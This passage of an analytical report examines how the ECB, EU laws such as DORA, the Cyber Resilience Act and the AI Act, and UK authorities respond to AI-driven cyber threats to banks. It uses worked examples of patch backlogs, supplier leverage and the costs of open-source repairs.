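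Without a total, the 20% share doesn't show how often incidents occur. It could be 10 incidents out of 50 or 100 out of 500. Even a total for 2025 or 2026 would be hard to compare with earlier years, because DORA introduced new reporting rules in January 2025. A rise could mean that banks had more incidents, or only that they had to report more of them.

Even a reliable total could be misleading, because a bank that monitors its systems well detects more incidents. For example, a bank that reports 12 incidents in a year and fixes each within an hour is better prepared than one that reports a single incident that stops its payments for four days. The length of incidents and the number of customers affected would be better measures of preparedness.

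### What banks did

There is little public evidence of what individual banks have done. In Spain, the former savings banks hired KPMG to prepare a plan against threats like Mythos, according to Realtid's August article. Most of these regional institutions became ordinary banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The group now ranges from CaixaBank, one of Spain's largest banks, to institutions with a handful of branches.

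A joint plan makes sense because much of the work is the same for every bank. If a study of how AI changes the threat costs €1.2 million, six banks sharing it pay €200,000 each. But each bank still has to list its own servers and decide which to repair first. If the consultants overlook something, all the banks may overlook it too. Hiring a consultancy is also only a first step, and it isn't evidence that any of these banks has become faster at installing patches.

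On 4 December EconoTimes reported that HSBC's technology teams would take the more drastic step of pausing non-mandatory system changes, because of security warnings about rapid AI development and new threats to encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptography findings the next day.

The ECB supervises HSBC's French subsidiary, HSBC Continental Europe, but not the group as a whole, which has its headquarters in London. The pause therefore shows how one large international bank reacted to the threat, but it is not clear evidence of a response to Buch's letter.

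The main benefit of such a pause is that it frees people. In the earlier example of a patch backlog, 120 critical patches arrived each week and the bank could test only 40. Suppose its testers also check 60 other changes a week, such as new features for the banking app, and that they can switch from one kind of work to the other:

| | Normal work | During a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Critical patches arriving per week | 120 | 120 |
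| Critical patches tested per week | 40 | 100 |
| Other changes tested per week | 60 | 0 |
| Patches waiting after ten weeks | 800 | 200 |
| Other changes postponed after ten weeks | 0 | 600 |

A patch that joins the queue after ten weeks would then wait two weeks to be tested instead of 20. Making fewer changes also leads to fewer accidental outages and makes an intruder's changes easier to notice.

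A bank can't keep postponing changes for long, however, because the 600 it postponed still need to be made. Some of them may improve security. For example, replacing an outdated system is not mandatory in most weeks, but Buch asked banks to do it, and a long pause would leave the old system in use for longer. The benefit of a pause depends on what the bank counts as mandatory. December is also a convenient month for one because many banks already limit system changes around the end of the year.

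Most large banks could afford to spend more on cyber defence. Their profitability has risen in recent years, and they pay out around half of their profits as dividends or share buybacks, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views of the Chair* (2026). For a bank with an annual profit of €200 million, spending another €5 million a year on security would take only 2.5% of that profit. Running costs also fell from 57.0% of banks' income in 2023 to 54.9% in 2024.

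A shortage of specialists probably limits the banks more than money does. If 110 banks try to hire the same specialists in the same autumn, salaries will rise faster than the number of specialists. Banks can train their own staff, but that takes longer than the 116 days they had to write their plans. Some banks are also under pressure to keep costs down, and a board may find it hard to approve spending that has no visible result when it works.

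EconoTimes reported that 85% of the euro-area banks that the ECB supervises already use generative AI, which produces text, code or images. This figure covers all uses, so a bank with a customer chatbot counts even if its security team has never used a model to search for vulnerabilities. AI tools also give banks more systems to protect. For example, a chatbot that can look up account balances gives attackers another possible way to reach that data.

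### What the ECB has said about the plans

Buch said on 7 December that the ECB was reviewing the plans and would share its findings and good practices with the industry. She was speaking at a Paris symposium organised by CEPR, a network of economists, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats from frontier AI*. She argued that pooling information from many banks could make all of them more resilient.

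The review was then 37 days old, so it isn't surprising that the ECB had not announced any results. Each JST can read its own bank's plan fairly quickly, but comparing about 110 plans takes longer. One bank may count a vulnerability as repaired when the patch is ready, while another may wait until every machine has it. The ECB can't say which bank is faster until these differences are resolved. Buch raised a similar problem in Paris when she called for common definitions in data that authorities share with each other.

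The SREP results published on 19 November don't show how supervisors judged the plans, because supervisors would have made most of their assessments before the plans arrived. In 2025 the ECB sent banks draft decisions by the end of July and final ones by the end of October, and it intended to keep broadly the same timetable in 2026. The small change in capital requirements is therefore little evidence of what supervisors thought of the plans. The overall CET1 requirement and guidance for 2027 is 11.3% of risk-weighted assets, up from 11.2%, as trend.at reported.

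According to EconoTimes, the ECB will next tell banks whether their responses meet its expectations or need more work. This private feedback will matter most to banks because an engineer at a bank with a weak plan needs to know exactly which systems the Joint Supervisory Team is worried about. A public report could not name those systems without helping attackers.

The findings shared with the whole industry would be more general. Data Governance Signal advises banks outside the ECB's direct supervision to expect these findings to become a benchmark. That seems likely, because national supervisors have few other examples to draw on when deciding what a small bank should do. But good practices tend to come from the best banks. A description of how one bank patches its exposed systems within 24 hours would be useful to other banks, but the public would not learn from it how many banks still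 need a month.

The plans are confidential, with good reason, because each may list a bank's weakest systems and the dates by which it hopes to repair them. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a plan is realistic, whether the board has provided enough money for it, or whether it deals with the weaknesses that supervisors had already found. Buch's remarks, as reported, also don't include how many plans arrived late or how many the ECB considers inadequate.

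The ECB could publish much more without naming any bank. It already publishes the distribution of SREP scores, and it combines groups of banks when one is so small that readers might work out an individual score. In the same way, it could publish the share of banks that meet their own patching deadlines, or the share that restored their core systems within the planned time in their latest test. An attacker would learn very little from either figure. If 30% of banks met their deadlines in January and 70% did a year later, the public would have good evidence that the plans were working.

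Until such figures exist, outsiders can only compare what banks and supervisors say with what happens. A year without a serious attack would be weak evidence of success, since most banks have such years anyway. A serious attack on one bank would not prove the plans had failed, especially if the bank noticed the intruder early and kept its payments running.

### What supervisors plan for 2027 to 2029

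In its priorities for the next three years, the ECB tells banks to strengthen their operational risk management and to have strategies and controls that keep up with new technology. Banks with unresolved material shortcomings will have to fix them faster. *Priorities & risks* does not commit the ECB to a set number of inspections or tests. Each joint supervisory team (JST) plans its own work within a "targeted risk tolerance framework", which lets it examine a bank's greatest risks closely and spend less time on the others. The ECB can adjust the priorities at any time if the risks change.

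The plans for the previous cycle, 2026 to 2028, give a better idea of what this could involve. PwC Legal's *Financial Services* lists on-site inspections of cyber and third-party risk, penetration testing, and reviews of cloud dependencies and IT change management. PwC Legal also expected targeted inspections of banks with persistent problems in their risk data. Since the ECB has kept operational resilience as its second priority, much of this work will probably continue.

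Inspections are the most direct way to check whether a bank is carrying out its plan. Inspectors can check a random sample of 50 machines for the patches listed in the bank's records, and find missing patches that the records alone would not reveal. But Buch offered in July to postpone some inspections so that banks' specialists could work on their defences. Until those inspections take place, supervisors have to rely on what the banks tell them.

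A review of change management would examine how a bank balances patching quickly against testing fully. Supervisors could check how long each of the bank's last 50 emergency patches took and how many caused an outage. A bank that took three weeks over each patch and never had an outage is probably too cautious. If a bank took one day over each and a fifth of them disrupted a service, it needs better tests or a way to undo a patch quickly.

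Penetration tests come closest to a real attack, but they are slow and expensive. DORA generally requires the financial firms that authorities select to undergo an advanced test on their live systems at least every three years. A bank that passed one in early 2026, before Mythos, might not have to take another until 2029. Authorities can ask for more frequent tests, and they have a strong case for doing so at banks last tested before attackers could use such models.

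The priorities also feed into the following year's SREP. If the ECB keeps its usual calendar, the first results that can fully reflect the action plans will come out in November 2027, 16 months after Buch's letter. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the security tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in those 16 months. But the JSTs follow the plans throughout the year and can intervene as soon as a bank falls behind. Supervisors will also get new data in February 2027 from the postponed IT Risk Questionnaire.

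## Is it enough to supervise banks one by one?

Supervising banks one by one is not enough, because banks depend on software that only other companies can repair. The ESRB published this view on the day Buch asked banks for their action plans. Several EU laws apply to suppliers and AI companies, but the one that deals most directly with slow repairs does not fully apply until December 2027. The ECB's approach is useful in the meantime, since banks can fix many of the weaknesses that supervisors have found.

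### Vulnerabilities that banks can't repair

In the earlier example of the faulty login routine, a researcher found the vulnerability on 1 March, the maker released a patch on 1 May, and a careful bank installed it on 16 May. The bank was vulnerable for 76 days after the discovery, and it could have shortened only the last 15. Halving its patching time under its action plan would cut the total by about a tenth, while halving the time the maker takes to release a patch would cut it by 40% and help all forty banks that use the program.

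However, counting days exaggerates the maker's share of the risk. Until 1 May an attacker had to find the mistake independently, but after that the patch showed where it was. Suppose the chance of an attack on this bank is 0.02% a day before the patch and 0.5% a day afterwards. The risk is about 1% over the maker's 61 days and 7% over the bank's 15, so the bank's speed matters more. But if AI makes an independent discovery ten times as likely, the risk during the maker's 61 days rises to about 11%. The case against relying on banks' own plans therefore gets stronger as capable models spread.

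In its July report, the ESRB wrote that efforts by individual institutions are "unlikely to be enough" when a vulnerability affects a critical provider, a shared technology or a widely used open-source component. It wanted AI companies, software makers, security firms, open-source developers and authorities to help too. But it also cited the ECB's action plans as an example for other authorities, so it considered them useful but incomplete.

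Banks can press suppliers through their contracts, but this works poorly with the largest suppliers. If a bank pays €2 million a year to a cloud company with a revenue of €100 billion, it provides 0.002% of that revenue. Even if 110 banks each paid that much and negotiated together, they would provide only about 0.2%. The company also knows that moving to a competitor could take a bank years. A small software maker that sells only to banks has much more reason to accept their terms.

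The criticism grew sharper in December. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported a call for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Authorities could give some quick answers within days, for example by publishing a short weekly list of the vulnerabilities banks should fix first and correcting it later if necessary.

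The ECB supervises banks but not their technology suppliers, so making those suppliers patch faster is harder. Pressure for speed could also lead a supplier to rush out a faulty update, which can disrupt many customers at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Authorities would have to check both how quickly suppliers release patches and how well they test them.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

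DORA gives the European Supervisory Authorities some power over suppliers. They designated 19 technology providers as critical in 2025, according to Finance Magnates' *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*. One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each provider and can demand documents, inspect the provider and recommend changes. This is more efficient than having every bank send the same supplier its own questionnaire, and inspectors can see things that a supplier wouldn't show a customer.

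In the first months after Mythos, the European Supervisory Authorities' oversight of critical providers consisted largely of asking questions. On 31 July, in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), the authorities reported that they had asked relevant providers how they were assessing the risks from the new AI models, what protection they had added and how they were using the models themselves. The answers helped set priorities for 2027, when the authorities expect their examinations to cover these threats.

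The overseer's powers are also weaker than those of a bank supervisor. A provider has 60 days to either agree to follow a recommendation or explain why it won't, and the overseer cannot fine it for refusing. If a provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day.

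If a provider ignores a recommendation, bank supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or stop using the service. This would also hurt the banks, because a bank that runs its payment system on a provider's computers can't move it in a week. Supervisors will therefore probably save this power for extreme cases.

Most suppliers are not on the list. A company that makes payment software may be indispensable to forty medium-sized banks but still too small to count as critical for the EU. Volunteers who maintain an open-source component may not have a contract with the banks that use it. In these cases, supervisors can only ask the banks what they are doing about the risk.

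### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation, applies to makers of software and hardware sold in the EU, whether or not their customers are banks. They must design their products securely and repair vulnerabilities "without delay" while they support the product. Those that fail to do so risk a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation comes closest to what the critics wanted in December, though it doesn't define "without delay" in days.

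The regulation's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is 17 months after Buch's letter. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting starts earlier, on 11 September 2026. A maker has to send authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack. This can help authorities alert other users, who still have to wait for a patch.

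Even after 2027, the regulation will leave a large gap, because its main requirements cover products sold before the deadline only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. A bank that bought a program in 2015 may keep using it for another decade. The regulation also largely leaves out cloud services, which other EU laws cover. The ESRB notes that financial firms must also comply if they put such products on the market, so banks can have duties as makers.

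Volunteers who do not sell their software are exempt from the main duties, which makes sense because the threat of fines might make them quit. The Commission wants to help them instead. It planned to launch a pilot campaign by the end of 2026 in which companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure sponsor important open-source projects by lending them staff or AI tools.

A bank can easily leave such help to others. Suppose repairing an open-source component costs €100,000 and is worth €20,000 to each of forty banks. The repair would be worth €800,000 to them together, but a bank that paid for it alone would lose €80,000, so none would. Each bank could follow an action plan that is sensible for itself, and the component could still go unrepaired. The Commission's campaign addresses this problem, but participation is voluntary, so it depends on some organisations being willing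 to pay for software that everyone uses.

### The AI Act and access to models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk", to assess and reduce the dangers their models create, including misuse in cyberattacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models and requiring better safeguards. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn from the EU market.

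These powers are strong against a company that sells a dangerous model with poor safeguards, but they do not help much with a model that people have already downloaded. A criminal outside the EU could also keep using a model that is no longer for sale inside it. A withdrawal would mainly affect law-abiding customers, including banks that use the model to search for vulnerabilities. The Commission therefore has good reason to ask for better safeguards before it considers a ban.

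The law also can't make a developer give European banks early access. The Commission and ENISA planned guidance for the end of 2026 on which kinds of organisation should qualify, what security they need, and what the EU would do if a company or a foreign government withdrew access again. The Commission would also consider buying access jointly with member states. But the guidance will not create new duties for AI companies, so they can still refuse.

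ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also setting up a secure platform where organisations can test AI tools on simulated systems. Participants have to bring their own access to the models and pay their own costs. The platform could therefore help a bank that has a model and is unsure how far to trust it, but not a bank still waiting for access.

### Coordination during an attack

The EU also has a framework for cyber incidents too large for one country's authorities to handle, the pan-European systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF). The ESRB describes it as an operational platform on which financial authorities exchange information and coordinate their response. The ESRB recommended the framework in 2021, and the European Supervisory Authorities developed it with the ECB, the ESRB and national authorities. It is already available, whereas the Cyber Resilience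 Act's main duties do not yet apply.

Suppose an attack hits a supplier with customers in eleven countries. One authority tells its banks to disconnect from the supplier immediately, while another tells its banks to stay connected so that salaries arrive on time. Payments between the two countries start to fail, and bank customers hear contradictory explanations. The framework lets the authorities compare what they know and agree on consistent advice.

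The framework cannot stop the attack or repair the supplier's software. Its members are authorities, so it does not include the software makers and AI companies that the ESRB wants to involve. It would also be too slow for the first minutes of an automated attack. It is likely to be most useful over the following days, when authorities have to decide which services to restore first and when banks can safely reconnect.

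### How other authorities have responded

On 15 May, before the ECB sent its letter, the UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They asked for much the same as Buch did later, including faster patching, informed boards, control of suppliers and tested recovery plans. They also told firms to consider whether they have suitable insurance. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes the statement, which adds no new requirements, as a clear signal of how the FCA will interpret existing rules.

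The European Supervisory Authorities' July statement advises all kinds of financial firms. In November, the EBA recommended that banks detect and contain attacks faster, recover better, test their defences with simulated attacks and share more information, according to EconoTimes.

US bank regulators had set no formal expectations by 29 May, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026).

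| Authority | Addressees | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, July | Significant institutions | 31 October for the action plan | Not binding |
| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury, May | UK-regulated financial firms and market infrastructures | None | No new expectations |
| European Supervisory Authorities, July | Financial firms in the EU | No date, but "without delay" for governance | Examples of good practice, no new requirements |
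| EBA, November | Banks in the EU and the European Economic Area | None mentioned by EconoTimes | Recommendations |

None of these documents creates new law. The main difference is that the ECB asks banks for a specific document by a specific date. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, calls the British approach more collaborative and less prescriptive. The British approach saves banks some paperwork, but without a deadline, a bank's board can more easily postpone the work. The ECB's approach also gives it about 110 plans to compare.

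In July, *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reported that the ECB's request covered the European units of four American banks, JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, and said it might preview what US regulators would eventually demand. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 already lets US regulators examine suppliers that perform certain services for banks.

The Bank of England has gone furthest in considering what happens when several firms fail together. On 9 July, its governor, Andrew Bailey, told the chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank's system-wide stress tests would probably have to put more weight on attacks that disrupt many firms at once or spread through shared suppliers (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). The ECB's 2024 test, by contrast, had each bank deal with an attack on its own systems.

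Bailey was also considering whether the most important services need stronger means of recovery. One is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank reinstalls everything on empty machines, cut off from the systems that attackers may still control. Another is a "stand-in facility" that provides a minimum service while the bank is down. A shared facility might, for example, let customers withdraw €100 a day until their bank reopens. It would protect customers even if the bank's own plan failed. But somebody would have to pay for a system that might never be needed, and the facility would also need protection from attackers.

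The UK is also setting up a regime for critical third parties. In July Bailey expected the Treasury to designate the first ones within days, but he warned that some important suppliers would fall below the threshold, as they do under DORA. According to UK Finance's *Frontier AI implications financial stability* (2026), the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) takes a broad view of important suppliers that includes telecoms, energy and AI companies, and points out that a supplier could disrupt many firms by shutting down a shared service as a precaution. The Bank also planned to consult on its rules for cyber and technology risk.

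No authority has given banks much practical help with getting the newest models. The UK statement suggests that firms consider AI-enabled defences but offers them no way to get restricted models. Bailey thought some restrictions were an important protection against misuse and wanted more international cooperation. The Commission's planned guidance would not be legally binding, but it goes further because it would at least show AI companies which European organisations ought to qualify for access.

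International bodies have so far produced plans and drafts. The G7's Cyber Expert Group, which the Bank of England chairs with the US Treasury, planned to speed up and expand its work on AI. In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed twelve practices for the responsible use of AI, including one on cyber and technology risk. These efforts could help countries ask banks for similar measures, so that an international bank would not have to write a different plan for each supervisor. But they are addressed to the financial sector, so they will not make software companies patch their products faster.

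### What banks can fix themselves

Defenders of the ECB's approach can reply that a bank chooses its suppliers and remains responsible for the services it buys. If it could pass on that responsibility, it could satisfy its supervisor by outsourcing a badly protected system. Bailey accepted both the objection and this reply in his letter. He wrote that work on a firm's own technology "can only go so far", so he expected firms to manage their suppliers and plan for one of them to fail.

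A bank can also protect itself against a vulnerability it cannot repair. In the login example, besides filtering out long user names, it could prepare another way to receive payment files. These measures help whether the mistake is in the bank's own code or someone else's.

Many known weaknesses are also inside the banks. Walker reported cyber or technology deficiencies at 92% of them, and the European Supervisory Authorities warned that old, unresolved findings could become more dangerous as attacks speed up. About four in five major technology incidents at euro-area banks did not begin with a third-party provider. That share doesn't measure the damage the incidents caused, but it shows that banks have many problems they can fix themselves.

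The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November support the same conclusion, because ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. A bank that leaves an old password active or a test server exposed can't blame a technology company. This may change if attackers begin to use models that find new vulnerabilities in well-maintained software, because good practice offers less protection against such attacks.

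The reply is too broad, because a bank can't control every supplier. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that firms "assess, monitor, and enforce" security standards across the whole supply chain, including open-source communities. A bank can check an open-source program, pay for improvements or choose another one, but it can't enforce standards on a volunteer who gives the program away. The authorities offer this as an example rather than a requirement, and a Joint Supervisory Team should read it that way.

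The action plans could also improve the oversight of suppliers. If sixty banks report that the same company takes more than a month to deliver critical patches, the ECB will know that the delay is widespread, which no single bank could have shown. It could pass this on to the European Supervisory Authorities, which could inspect the company if it is on their list of critical providers. If it isn't, they would have evidence for adding it.
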